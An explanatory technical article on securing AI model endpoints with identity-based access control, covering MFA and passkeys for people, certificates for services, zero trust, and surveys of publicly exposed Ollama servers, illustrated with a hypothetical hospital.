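# Identity-based access control for AI model endpoints: multi-factor authentication for people and certificates for services

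## What a model endpoint is and who calls it

An AI model runs on a server, and people and programs reach it over a network. Its inference endpoint is the network address where the model accepts inputs and returns outputs. Some organisations run models on their own machines, others rent access from a company that hosts the model, and many do both. Either way, the endpoint is an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one piece of software can send to another. A caller is any person, program or AI agent that sends the endpoint a request.

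Access control at an endpoint must determine who sent a request and whether that caller is allowed to have what they requested. Identity-based access control determines both from the caller's proof of identity, and gives little weight to where on the network the request came from. People prove their identity by signing in with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires at least two different kinds of proof, such as a device and a PIN. Programs use certificates or short-lived tokens.

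A hypothetical hospital group hosts one model, which summarises patient notes, and rents a second from an outside provider for work that involves no patient details, such as translating leaflets. The callers are 400 clinicians using a web application, a nightly batch service, six engineers who administer the system, and one contractor from a software supplier.

### The path of one request

Suppose a clinician wants a summary of a patient's notes before a ward round.

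1. The clinician opens the web application in a browser. The application finds no current session, so it redirects the browser to the hospital's identity provider, the system that authenticates people and programs and issues signed statements about who they are. The clinician signs in there with MFA.
2. The browser comes back with a one-time code. The application exchanges the code, directly with the identity provider, for a signed statement naming the clinician and for an access token, a secret string that expires within minutes or hours. The browser gets only a session cookie.
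3. The clinician picks a patient and asks for a summary. The application matches the cookie to the session, checks that this clinician may see this patient, and fetches the notes.
4. The application sends the notes to the gateway, a server in front of the models that checks requests before passing them on. It proves its own identity with a certificate and attaches the access token, which identifies the clinician.
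5. The gateway verifies the certificate and the token, decides whether to allow the request, and forwards it to the model server, the software that loads the model and runs it.
6. The model server produces the summary, which travels back through the gateway and the application to the browser.

This sequence adapts the stricter of two designs in the *Identity and Access Management Whitepaper* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after open-source software for running services in data centres. The lighter design checks callers at the edge of a cluster of machines and trusts everything inside. CNCF considers that adequate for non-sensitive data or restricted networks. The hospital handles many patient notes, and they are sensitive, so it needs the stricter design, with a check at every program that handles the request.

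A check in the web application protects only against people who use that application, because anyone who can reach the gateway directly skips it. The gateway is the natural place for the main check because every legitimate request passes through it. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) says a gateway should match each request to its intended endpoint, apply that endpoint's policy (such as authentication and rate limits), and route the request to a running copy of the service.

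CNCF lists the steps for verifying an access token. The gateway checks the token's signature, period of validity, and issuer. It checks the audience, which is the service the token is for, so the model gateway rejects a token for the hospital's rota system. It also confirms that the account behind the token is still active and that nobody has revoked the token.

The model server can also check identity, but its built-in check may cover much less than it appears to. vLLM is an open-source model server whose operator can set an API key, a long-lived secret that callers must attach to their requests. According to vLLM's *Security*, the key protects only paths that begin with certain prefixes, chiefly /v1. The /invocations path on the same server runs the same model without a key. Callers can use other unprotected paths to pause the server, cancel requests in progress or change the model's weights.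 An optional second interface, on a separate port, has no authentication.

vLLM therefore recommends a reverse proxy (a server that receives requests on another server's behalf, which is what the gateway is here) that forwards only an approved list of paths and blocks the rest. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, written for a different model server, likewise recommends a proxy or load balancer that handles encryption and user authorisation. For the hospital this means that the model server should accept requests from the gateway and from nothing else. A gateway that callers can walk around does very little.

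With the rented model, the hospital controls a request only until it reaches the provider. The hospital can decide which of its callers may send requests out, and it can route those requests through its own gateway. The provider's systems then check each request, and the hospital can use only the kinds of credential that the provider accepts.

### Authentication, authorisation and the credentials behind them

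Authentication establishes which caller sent a request, and authorisation decides whether that caller may perform the requested action. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs to an account. It defines authorising as a decision to grant access, usually an automated one that evaluates the caller's attributes. A system that only authenticates callers would give a patient's notes to the hospital's contractor, who may have no legitimate reason to read them.

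Most credentials in everyday use, such as API keys, access tokens and session cookies, are bearer credentials, which are secret strings that work for whoever holds them. NIST similarly defines a bearer assertion as one that its presenter can offer on its own as proof of identity. Bearer credentials are convenient because the caller only has to attach the string and the server only has to compare or verify it. But the caller sends the string with every request, so every server that receives it and every log that records it by mistake then holds a working copy. An API key usually works until somebody replaces it. An access token limits the damage by expiring, though a thief who copies one can use it until then.

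A caller can use a private key to authenticate without sending a secret. The key is one half of a mathematically linked pair, and its owner can safely publish the other half, the public key. To authenticate a caller, the server sends it a fresh random value. The caller signs the value with its private key and returns the signature, which the server verifies with the public key. An eavesdropper who captures the signature can't reuse it, because the server sends a different value each time. NIST calls this exchange a challenge-response protocol.

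The server still has to establish whose public key it is using. It does this with a client certificate, a document that ties the caller's name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority the server has been configured to accept. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identities with certificates. The web application identifies itself to the gateway this way in step 4.

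None of this helps much if the private key sits in an ordinary file that an intruder can copy. The claim that the key never leaves its holder is true only if hardware or the operating system prevents anyone from exporting it. Keys can also protect tokens. In CNCF's stricter design, the identity provider must bind each outside client's token to a key that the client holds, so a copied token fails without the key.

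The identity provider saves each service from keeping its own list of users and passwords. When a clinician signs in, the web application receives a signed statement saying so, verifies the signature, and relies on the statement without ever seeing the clinician's PIN. The hospital can then require MFA and close the accounts of people who leave in one place, although existing sessions and tokens may keep working for a short time after an account is closed. Identity providers can do the same for programs by issuing short-lived tokens to running services. However, anyone who takes over the identity provider can pose as any clinician or engineer in the group, so its administrators' accounts need at least as much protection as those of anyone who calls a model.

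### What an unauthorised caller can gain

Computing time is the most obvious thing to steal from a model endpoint. Running a large model occupies expensive processors, and at a rented endpoint the provider bills the customer whose credential came with the request. A single request can be expensive because vLLM, by default, lets a caller ask for up to 16,384 separate outputs for one input, and memory and processor time grow in proportion to that number. vLLM suggests a limit of around 64 or 128 for servers open to the public.

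For a hospital, losing data is worse. A program fetches the notes for the model, and if it uses its own broad account and lets the caller name the patient, an intruder can read any record in the system one summary at a time. The model server may also fetch data itself. For example, vLLM can download images and other media from addresses that callers supply. Unless the operator restricts those addresses, a malicious caller can point the server at internal services the caller could not reach directly.

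Some deployments connect the model to tools that can search the web, run code or update a booking. A caller who can steer the model can then steer those tools. vLLM enables no tool servers by default, but its optional demonstration tools include one that runs model-written code in a container. According to vLLM's documentation, this container may be able to reach the host's network because it isn't isolated by default.

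An intruder may also want capabilities that the model's developer has restricted. If a developer offers a sensitive capability, such as advanced security testing, only to vetted customers, its systems have to recognise those customers by their credentials. Someone who steals one of these credentials can then use the capability without being vetted.

Stolen computing time appears on a bill, but if a stranger reads summaries, the logs are the only place it might show. This is a good reason to follow CNCF's rule that each program on the path should log every request, with a unique identifier and the authorisation decision, and never log the access token.

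### The inventory of callers

The first task is to list every caller, because a forgotten caller won't be assigned a way to prove its identity. The hospital's list is longer than its head count suggests.

| Caller | Person or program | What it needs | Proof that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 clinicians | People | Summaries of notes for patients in their care | MFA at the identity provider, through the web application |
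| Web application | Program | To send clinicians' requests to the gateway | Client certificate, plus the clinician's access token on each request |
| Nightly batch service | Program | Summaries of the day's notes from the hosted model; translations from the rented one | Client certificate for the hosted model; short-lived access token for the rented one |
| Six engineers | People | To restart servers, change settings and load new model versions, without reading notes | MFA with a passkey, a cryptographic sign-in credential that works only with its own site |
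| One contractor | Person | To test the software with made-up notes until the contract ends | MFA, on an account with an end date |
| Gateway | Program | To pass approved requests to the model server | Client certificate |

The web application and the gateway are easy to leave out because nobody thinks of them as users, but they make the network connections. An intruder who can impersonate the web application may be able to send requests as any of the 400 clinicians. Any script that an engineer leaves running unattended also needs a row, with an identity separate from the engineer's. For the batch service's calls to the rented model, Microsoft describes a suitable method on its own cloud, in which the program exchanges a token from an identity provider it already uses for a short-lived access token. Whether the hospital can do this depends on the model's provider.

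The table divides people from programs because a program cannot answer an MFA prompt. The prompt serves partly to confirm that a person is present and means to sign in, which the person shows by pressing a button or touching a sensor. NIST calls this authentication intent and treats it as a defence against malicious software that tries to sign in from the user's machine without the user knowing. The batch service runs at two in the morning, when nobody is there to press the button. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* states that the identities of programs can't perform MFA, and Microsoft says in separate guidance that enforcing it on them would severely disrupt the applications.

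An engineer could get a batch service past the prompt by giving it a password and the secret seed that generates one-time codes, but the second factor would add almost no security because the program would store both secrets together, where one theft could take both. It is better for a program to have one strong proof of identity: a private key that is hard to copy, with a short-lived certificate issued only after the platform has confirmed which program is requesting it.

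Published guidance follows the same division. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga et al., 2025), the NIST standard for online identity, uses "person" for natural persons only and does not explicitly address authentication between machines. The hospital can take its sign-in rules for clinicians from that standard but needs another source for the batch service. CNCF's guidance covers both, and its stricter design requires MFA for people and mutual TLS between programs.

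Programs also need closer record-keeping. According to IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, a system can continually reassess a human account's access according to risk, while a non-human account's access is typically fixed when the account is created. Microsoft notes that program identities often have no formal lifecycle. The personnel department processes a clinician's resignation, but there is often no equivalent step when a batch job is retired, so each program in the inventory should have a named person responsible for it.

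The opposite mistake is to give a person a program's credential. An engineer with a long-lived API key on a laptop can reach the model without an authentication prompt, and so can anyone who copies the key. The gateway would receive the same valid key from either and could not distinguish the engineer from the other person.

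## Why a caller's place on the network is not enough

Many organisations protect an internal service by limiting who can reach it. A firewall filters traffic by address and port (a number that identifies a service on a machine) and drops most connections from the internet. Staff at home connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that gives a laptop an address on the internal network. Partners get in if their addresses are on an allow-list. The service then treats every request that arrives as coming from the organisation's own people.

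An identity check helps protect a hospital's model server even when only callers inside the network can reach it, because real networks include devices that don't belong to the hospital and people who aren't entitled to use the model. Limiting access to the internal network is still useful. Almost everyone who might attack the server is outside the hospital, and a firewall stops them before they can send it anything. People inside have already passed some check, such as a door badge or a VPN sign-in. The rule also adds no work for clinicians and protects old software that has no sign-in of its own.

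### An infected workstation beside the model server

Suppose the model server shares a network with the ward workstations and accepts any request from that network. A ward clerk opens an email attachment containing malicious software. The software connects out to a machine the attacker controls, and the firewall allows this because workstations routinely browse the web. The attacker can now send commands back through that connection. The software tries neighbouring addresses, finds a machine that answers on a port model servers commonly use, and sends it a request. The model server accepts the request because it comes from the shared network.

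The model server keeps no archive of patient notes, so the intruder can't request records from it directly. But they can use its processors, and on a vLLM server with the unprotected paths described earlier, they can also pause the server or change the model's weights. Clinicians would then be reading summaries from the altered model. If the program that fetches the notes also trusts internal addresses, the intruder can read records too.

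In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) call this kind of spread lateral movement and count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. They say perimeter firewalls help block attackers from the internet but are less useful against attacks from inside and do not protect remote workers or cloud services.

The attack on the model server fails if the server requires the gateway's client certificate. The workstation doesn't have the gateway's private key, so the server rejects the connection before reading any prompt.

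The infected workstation is still dangerous. If a clinician is signed in on it, the malware may be able to send requests through the clinician's session, and the gateway would accept them. The intruder could see only what that clinician is allowed to see, and the log would show whose account to close. To reduce this risk, Rose and colleagues want the organisation to assess the device as well as the user, for example by checking whether the device's software is up to date.

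### Tricking a trusted server

An outsider can sometimes reach the model server without first breaking into a machine on the internal network. They can use server-side request forgery, the trick described earlier of giving a server an internal address to fetch. For example, the hospital's public website might produce a large-print version of any web page, and an outsider could enter the model server's internal address. The web server is in the data centre, so its request comes from an approved address, and it shows the outsider the reply. The outsider often controls only the request's address, not its body, which might be enough to list the models but not to submit a prompt.

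Attackers can also trick the model server itself into connecting to their systems. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a campaign against Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine. The attackers sent servers specially written addresses for a model registry, a site from which Ollama downloads models. The servers then connected to the attackers' systems, and these connections confirmed that the servers were responding.

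A certificate check stops the large-print trick as long as the website has no certificate that the model server accepts. The check would fail if a program attached its own credentials to requests for any address a stranger types in.

### What an address identifies

A network address identifies a point of connection, often only temporarily. Network address translation lets many machines share one public address. The provider of the hospital's rented model may therefore see the same address on requests from the batch service, an engineer's laptop and a visitor on the guest Wi-Fi, and an allow-list that includes that address would admit them all.

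Inside a data centre, a platform that runs programs in containers gives each container an address when it starts and may later give the same address to another. A rule that admits the batch service's address on Monday could therefore admit an unrelated program on Tuesday. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, add that proxies and load balancers hide the original caller's address. The hospital's design has this effect because every legitimate request reaches the model server from the gateway, whichever of the 400 clinicians made it.

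Even a stable address reveals little about what the caller is allowed to do. The six engineers and the contractor might work in one office and share a range of addresses. The engineers are allowed to restart the server but not read notes, and the contractor is allowed to send only made-up notes. A typical firewall rule, which permits one range of addresses to reach one machine on one port, can't enforce either limit. Chandramouli and Butcher contrast this with a rule that names the calling service and allows it a single type of request on a single path.

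### How one setting makes a local model public

A perimeter also depends on nobody opening it by accident, and Ollama is a well-documented example. By default, it listens on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses to refer to itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect. Ollama's local API requires no sign-in, and few people would see a need for one under that default.

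*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, explains how an owner can expose a model by changing its listening address to 0.0.0.0, which means every network connection the machine has. An owner might do this just to use the model from a second computer. If the machine is behind the hospital's firewall, the model becomes available to the internal network, including any infected workstation. If it is a rented cloud machine with a public address and nothing blocks the port, anyone on the internet can use the model. The setting lets more callers reach the model without adding any check on who they are.

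Besides asking questions, these callers can delete models and create new ones with instructions they choose, according to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026). The author tried a deletion on a private server, which removed the model without requiring a credential.

Some owners don't realise that outsiders can reach their AI systems. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise told IT Brew in *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) that firms leave a model open so employees can get to it easily and "probably don't know that attackers can find it". In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Benjamin Marr, an engineer at the security company Intruder, describes finding AI systems on the open internet whose users clearly thought the systems were internal.

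### Counting the exposed servers

SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for public Ollama servers for 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries. Most of these hosts were transient, and 36% appeared exactly once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations.

Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model use connected tools. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tool calling and weak authentication the most severe risk it found. The servers reported this capability themselves, so the figure doesn't establish how many had a working tool connected.

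The study also found many hosts on home internet connections. Websites tend to trust home addresses as belonging to ordinary people, so an attacker who sends traffic through an exposed home server could fool a service that judges callers by the reputation of their address.

Other counts differ from 175,108 by up to a factor of 150, mainly because the researchers counted different things. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* relied on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so it missed anything Shodan hadn't indexed or recognised. It also missed servers because it focused on standard ports. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covered all 65,535 ports on a single day and found over a quarter of the servers on ports other than the standard one. It then excluded hosts that offered more than 45 services, because these were probably honeypots, decoys that security researchers set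 up to attract attackers. Marr searched for host names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "llm", and sent "Hello" to servers that listed a model.

insecurestack repeated the Shodan search in April 2026, and longform.social (2026) compared Shodan with Censys in May. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned again on 10 November 2026.

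| Count | Method | Exposed Ollama servers | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Running total over 293 days | 175,108 | About 23,000 in the persistent core |
| Cisco, September 2025 | Shodan index | 1,139 | 214 answered with a live model |
| Censys, September 2025 | One-day snapshot | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely honeypots | About 1,500 answered a prompt |
| Marr | Host names, then a test prompt | Over 5,200 | 1,652 answered |
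| insecurestack, April 2026 | Shodan index | Over 25,000 | 8–12% of a sample of 254 in the EU were running a model when checked |
| longform.social, May 2026 | Shodan and Censys compared | About 25,000–30,000 | |
| Rapid7, November 2026, in Cornelißen | Scan of servers and their model lists | 7,675 | 4,209 had signs of access by outsiders |

The replies matter more than the totals for judging the risk, because a server that answers a stranger's prompt has no effective access control at that moment. Servers that don't answer aren't necessarily safe. Most of those in Cisco's sample had no model loaded, and an outsider could have supplied one.

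A trend is hard to read from the table. The Shodan figure rose about 22-fold between September 2025 and April 2026, but insecurestack attributes part of the rise to better indexing. Rapid7's lower November figure comes from a different kind of scan, so it doesn't show a decline. The best evidence of growth is probably a comparison by one organisation over time, such as the nine-month rise in exposures of AI tools generally that Underhill (2026) reports in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*.

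Scans can't show what proportion of Ollama users make this mistake, because nobody knows how many installations stay private. They also usually can't distinguish a student's project from a company's production system. But Marr concluded from the replies to "Hello" that a few of the exposed systems were designed to process sensitive medical data.

Outsiders find these servers. Rapid7 found marker names in the model lists of 3,091 of them, some containing the server's own address, and found models downloaded from a bare IP address on 1,817. People mapping the internet, rather than thieves, may have left some of these traces, but whoever left them was able to change the server. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes a criminal operation that searched for Ollama, vLLM and similar servers without authentication, tested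 the quality of their answers, and sold access at a discount.

### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach in which a service does not grant access merely because of where a request comes from or who owns the device. Rose and colleagues trace the idea to a US defence strategy called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group that publicised the limits of fixed network defences in 2004. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Google's BeyondCorp, a well-known early example, based access to internal applications on each employee's identity and the state of their device, so staff could use the applications from any network without a VPN.

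*Zero Trust Architecture* sets out seven tenets. Four of them bear directly on a model endpoint:

- "Network location alone does not imply trust." Requests from inside must meet the same security requirements as requests from outside.
- The organisation grants access for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs. Access to one resource doesn't carry over to another.
- The decision takes account of the caller's identity, the state of the device and other circumstances, which may include network location.
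- Authentication and authorisation come before access, with MFA for some or all resources. The service may check again during a session, for instance after unusual activity.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences. They compare a perimeter to airport security, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then mix freely near the gates. Everyone beyond the checkpoint counts as trusted, so the area beyond it should be as small as possible. If the hospital moves its check from the outer firewall to the gateway, that area shrinks from the whole internal network to the stretch between the gateway and the model server. A certificate check at the model server removes most of that stretch from the trusted area.

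Chandramouli and Butcher turn these principles into five checks for services that call one another. The services encrypt every connection, and each proves its identity with a short-lived credential. The receiving service then checks what the calling service may do. It also verifies the identity of the person behind the request, who should have signed in with MFA that resists phishing (tricks that lead people to sign in at a false site). Finally, it confirms that this person may act on this particular resource. In the hospital, this last check, which a firewall could not perform, stops a clinician from reading the notes of someone else's patient.

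### What network controls still contribute

A firewall is still worth keeping, because a model server that the internet can't reach won't turn up in Shodan, where Cisco's tool found over 1,000 Ollama servers in its first ten minutes. *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* recommends firewalls and private networks alongside authentication. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) advises operators to keep a model server on its local-only address where possible and to put remote access behind a VPN or a proxy that authenticates callers.

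A VPN often verifies a person's identity well, sometimes with MFA, but it usually doesn't pass the result to the model server. The request arrives from an internal address and doesn't identify the person who signed in or the program on the laptop that sent it.

Network rules also limit the damage after a break-in. The hospital can put the model server on its own segment, a part of the network with a firewall around it, and let only the gateway connect to the model's port. The infected workstation then can't reach the server. Outbound rules can block the server from opening connections to the internet, which it rarely needs to do once its model is installed. Blocking those connections would have defeated the registry trick that ThaiCERT describes.

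Network rules may help most by giving engineers time to fix software flaws. An identity check is software, and a flaw in it, or in the code that runs before it, can let an attacker past without any credential. When Marr sampled installations of one AI tool, over 90% had serious known vulnerabilities. A week later a new flaw that let attackers run their own code had appeared, and none of the installations had a fix for it. If such a flaw appeared in the hospital's model server, a network rule that admits only the gateway would leave very few machines able to exploit it while the engineers installed an update.

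For the rented model, the hospital may be able to use a private link, which connects its cloud network to the provider's service without using the public internet. It should first confirm that the link works with the credentials it plans to use. Some providers may also let a customer restrict a credential to certain network addresses. This restriction would stop a thief who copies the hospital's API key and tries it from home, but not one who has already broken into the hospital's network.

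For these reasons Chandramouli and Butcher recommend combining network rules with identity rules, which they judge safer than using either alone. They also note that some regulations, such as the security standard for card payments, still require network controls. The combination makes sense because the network rule that only the gateway may connect to the model server rarely changes, while the identity rules for people and programs change whenever someone joins, leaves or moves to another ward.

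The hospital should require each request to come from an expected place and also carry valid proof of identity. Many organisations instead skip MFA for anyone on the internal network, which makes location a substitute for identity. Under that exemption, an attacker using the infected workstation on the ward would not need a second factor to sign in.

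## Multi-factor sign-in for users and administrators

Clinicians complete MFA at the identity provider when they sign in. The session cookie and access token then serve as proof of that sign-in on every request. A clinician who asks for thirty summaries in a morning may use the second factor only once, while the application checks the cookie thirty times.

When an organisation says its model requires MFA, it usually means the gateway accepts only tokens that the identity provider issued after MFA. This protects the model only if the provider required a second factor and nobody has since copied the session cookie or the token.

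### A clinician's sign-in through OpenID Connect

OpenID Connect is a standard that lets an application hand sign-in over to an identity provider. It adds identity to OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access that doesn't authenticate anyone by itself. CNCF recommends one version for people, the authorisation code flow with PKCE, an addition that makes a stolen one-time code useless. The hospital's sign-in works like this:

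1. The web application generates three random values, called the state, the nonce and the code verifier, and stores them. It redirects the browser to the identity provider with the state, the nonce and a hash of the verifier (a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original). The request can also specify a level of authentication and how recent the sign-in must be.
2. The clinician signs in with MFA. If the browser already has a suitable session with the identity provider, the provider may skip this step.
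3. The identity provider sends the browser back with a one-time code and the state. The application compares the state with its stored copy, which stops an attacker from slipping a different sign-in into the clinician's browser.
4. The application sends the code and the verifier directly to the identity provider, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash from step 1. A thief who copied the code from the browser doesn't have the verifier.
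5. The identity provider returns an access token and an ID token, which is the signed statement about the clinician. The application checks the ID token, starts a session and gives the browser a cookie.

The ID token consists of named entries called claims. After verifying the signature, the application should check these:

| Claim | What it records | What the application checks |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The identity provider that issued the token | It is the hospital's provider |
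| aud | The application the token is for | It is this web application |
| exp | When the token expires | That time has not passed |
| nonce | The random value from step 1 | It matches the stored value, so nobody is replaying an old token |
| sub | A fixed identifier for the clinician | It belongs to an active account |
| auth_time | When the clinician last authenticated | It is recent enough |
| acr | The level of authentication reached, under a name both sides have agreed | It is at least the level the hospital requires |
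| amr | The methods used, such as "otp" for a one-time code or "hwk" for a hardware-protected key | The list includes a permitted method |

The evidence of MFA is in the auth_time, acr and amr claims, which developers can easily overlook because sign-in works without them. An application can request a level of authentication, but the standard normally treats the request as a preference, so the provider may sign the user in at a lower level and report that level in acr. An application that requests MFA but doesn't check acr would then accept a password alone.

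The acr and amr claims are both optional, and providers fill them in differently. The hospital's engineers should sign in to a test account with each permitted method and check which values the token contains. They also need auth_time to tell when the user signed in, because an identity provider can issue a new token at noon based on a sign-in at eight.

### Codes, prompts and passkeys

The identity provider can text a short code to the clinician's phone, but someone who persuades the mobile company to move the clinician's number to another SIM card receives the codes instead. An authenticator app avoids the phone network. The app and the identity provider share a secret from setup, and each combines it with the current time to calculate the same short-lived code.

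A push prompt asks the clinician to approve the sign-in on a phone. An attacker who already has the password can send prompts until the clinician taps "approve" to make them stop. Better versions of the prompt require the clinician to type a number from the sign-in screen into the phone. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that attackers can intercept, redirect or manipulate text codes and push notifications.

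A passkey uses a private key to sign a fresh random value. The clinician unlocks the key with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, so one action proves possession of the device and supplies a second factor. A phone maker's cloud service or a password manager copies a synced passkey between the clinician's devices. A hardware-bound passkey stays on one device, such as a USB security key.

NIST's SP 800-63B-4 (2025), the authentication volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, defines three authenticator assurance levels (AALs). AAL1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. AAL2 requires two different factors, and the service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. AAL3 requires two factors, phishing resistance, and a private key that cannot be exported from its hardware.

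| Method | Can a relay phishing site use it? | Another weakness | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and text code | Yes | Takeover of the phone number | AAL2, with restrictions |
| Password and authenticator code | Yes | Theft of the shared secret | AAL2 |
| Password and push prompt | Yes | Approval of a sign-in that someone else started | AAL2, if the person transfers a code between devices |
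| Synced passkey | No | Takeover of the account that syncs it | AAL2 |
| Hardware-bound passkey | No | Loss of the device | AAL3, if the device meets NIST's other requirements |

CNCF recommends AAL2 or higher for people. But AAL2 covers both codes sent by text message and synced passkeys, so a supplier that claims to meet it may still be open to phishing. The hospital should ask which methods the supplier permits.

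Passkeys need not slow clinicians down. Amazon says 465 million of its customers had enrolled passkeys by the first quarter of 2026 and sign in six times faster than with a username and password, according to Biometric Update's *Yubico touts proven security protection for OpenAI trusted access program*. These are Amazon's own figures, and its customers mostly use their own devices. On a ward, where several people share a workstation, a security key that each clinician carries may work better than a passkey stored on the computer.

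### How a relay site captures a code and a session

In relay phishing, also called adversary-in-the-middle phishing, the attacker's server sits between the real sign-in page and the victim, such as a clinician who uses a password and an authenticator code.

1. The attacker registers a web name that resembles the hospital's and emails the clinician a link, perhaps with a warning about an expiring account.
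2. The clinician opens the link. The attacker's server fetches the hospital's real sign-in page and displays it under the false name.
3. The clinician types a username and password, which the server passes to the real identity provider.
4. The identity provider asks for a code. The server shows the request, the clinician types the code, and the server passes it on within seconds, while it still works.
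5. The identity provider accepts the sign-in. The session cookie goes to the attacker's server, because that server made the connection.
6. The attacker loads the cookie into another browser and is signed in as the clinician. The server can send the clinician on to the real application, so nothing seems wrong.

Typing a number into a push prompt doesn't prevent this, because the fake page can show the number from the real one. The clinician did start the sign-in they are approving, but they don't know it is passing through another server.

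A passkey stops the attack at step 4. When the clinician registered the passkey, the device created a key pair for the hospital's web name. At each sign-in, the browser checks the page's name and offers only passkeys registered for that name. The false site has a different name, so the browser finds no passkey to use. If the attacker's page requests the hospital's passkey by name, the browser refuses because the page doesn't belong to the hospital.

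As a further check, the signature covers the random value from the identity provider and the name of the site, so the provider would reject a signature made for the false name. These checks work even if the clinician doesn't notice that the address is misspelt.

The attacker can still steer the user to a weaker sign-in method. The relay can hide the passkey option and show only "sign in another way", and if the account still accepts a password and a code, the attack works as before. The hospital therefore gets the full benefit of passkeys only if it disables the older methods for that account, including any that account recovery accepts.

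### What the evidence shows

The best-known figures on MFA's effectiveness come from Microsoft. For *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues studied business accounts with suspicious activity in Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's identity provider. They estimated how often attackers took over accounts with and without MFA, using manual account reviews and a statistical method for scaling up from a known group. They found that MFA reduced the risk of takeover by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts whose credentials had leaked. Dedicated authenticator apps protected accounts better than codes sent by text message.

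The researchers didn't assign MFA at random. Organisations that turn it on may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. The averages also depend on which attacks were common, and most attacks just try guessed or leaked passwords. More than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks, according to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*. Almost any second factor stops an attacker who has only a list of passwords, so a high average doesn't show that text codes would protect a clinician from a relay site.

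Relay phishing and session theft have grown since Meyer's study. In the 2024 edition of its report, Microsoft reported a 146% rise in relay phishing and estimated 39,000 incidents of token theft a day, though it noted that password attacks still compromised far more accounts. These are one company's detections, and better detection could explain some of the increase. They also don't measure how likely an attack on the hospital's own clinicians is. But phishing-resistant methods cost little more to run than codes once staff have suitable devices, so the hospital has little reason to choose a method that a relay site can defeat.

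### What MFA leaves open

Even a hardware-bound passkey protects only the sign-in. Malware on a workstation can copy the session cookie afterwards, which lets an attacker use the account without signing in. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes this as a common form of attack. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works. Binding the session to a key on the device is a stronger defence, where the browser and application support it. If the hospital suspects a theft, it must end the sessions as well as replace the credentials, because a new password doesn't necessarily invalidate an old cookie.

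Attackers can also get round MFA through account recovery. An attacker can phone the help desk, claim to be a doctor who has lost a phone, and ask for a new device on the account. The account's security then depends on the questions the help desk asks. Privacy Guides lists deceiving support staff as a common way to take over accounts. The hospital could require staff to collect replacement keys in person and show an identity badge. It could also alert the account holder whenever somebody adds or removes a sign-in method.

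A signed-in user may also create an API key. For example, an engineer might sign in to the rented model's console with a security key and generate an API key that then works for months without MFA.

### Administrators first

The hospital should give phishing-resistant sign-in to its six engineers before its 400 clinicians. A thief with a clinician's session can read the notes of that clinician's patients. An engineer's session would let the thief remove the controls that limit everyone else, because the engineer's console can issue API keys, change the gateway's rules and switch off the certificate checks that keep other machines away from the model server.

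Administrators of the identity provider belong in the same group, even if they never use a model. Their work includes registering applications and setting authorisation policy, and one of them could add a passkey to a clinician's account or exempt a group from MFA. CNCF lists misconfiguration and excessive privileges as the typical risks that administrators introduce. Giving each of the six engineers two hardware keys means buying twelve, which is easier to arrange than a change for every ward.

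An administrator should also authenticate again before a sensitive action, such as creating an API key, loading a model version or adding a sign-in method. The console sends the browser back to the identity provider and uses OpenID Connect's max_age setting to request a sign-in within, for example, the last five minutes. Someone with a stolen session could delete max_age as the request passes through the browser, so the console must confirm that the auth_time claim in the new token is recent, and should refuse the action if the claim is missing. A newer standard, RFC 9470, lets an API reject a request and indicate that it requires a stronger or more recent sign-in.

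A tap on a security key can ensure that a verified human authorises a consequential AI action only if the service requires the tap at the time of that action. Biometric Update's article on Yubico, which makes the YubiKey security keys, presents the tap as a way to provide this assurance. A tap at nine in the morning shows that the engineer was present then, but a program running in the same session may act all afternoon.

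SP 800-63B-4 recommends that people at AAL2 sign in again after at most 24 hours, or after an hour of inactivity. At AAL3, it requires a new sign-in after at most 12 hours and recommends an inactivity limit of 15 minutes. If sessions are very short, staff who face constant prompts may approve them without looking, or leave a colleague's session open to avoid another prompt.

The web application and the identity provider keep separate sessions, so the sign-out button should end both. Otherwise, on a shared ward workstation, the next person to click "sign in" may enter as the previous clinician without seeing a prompt.

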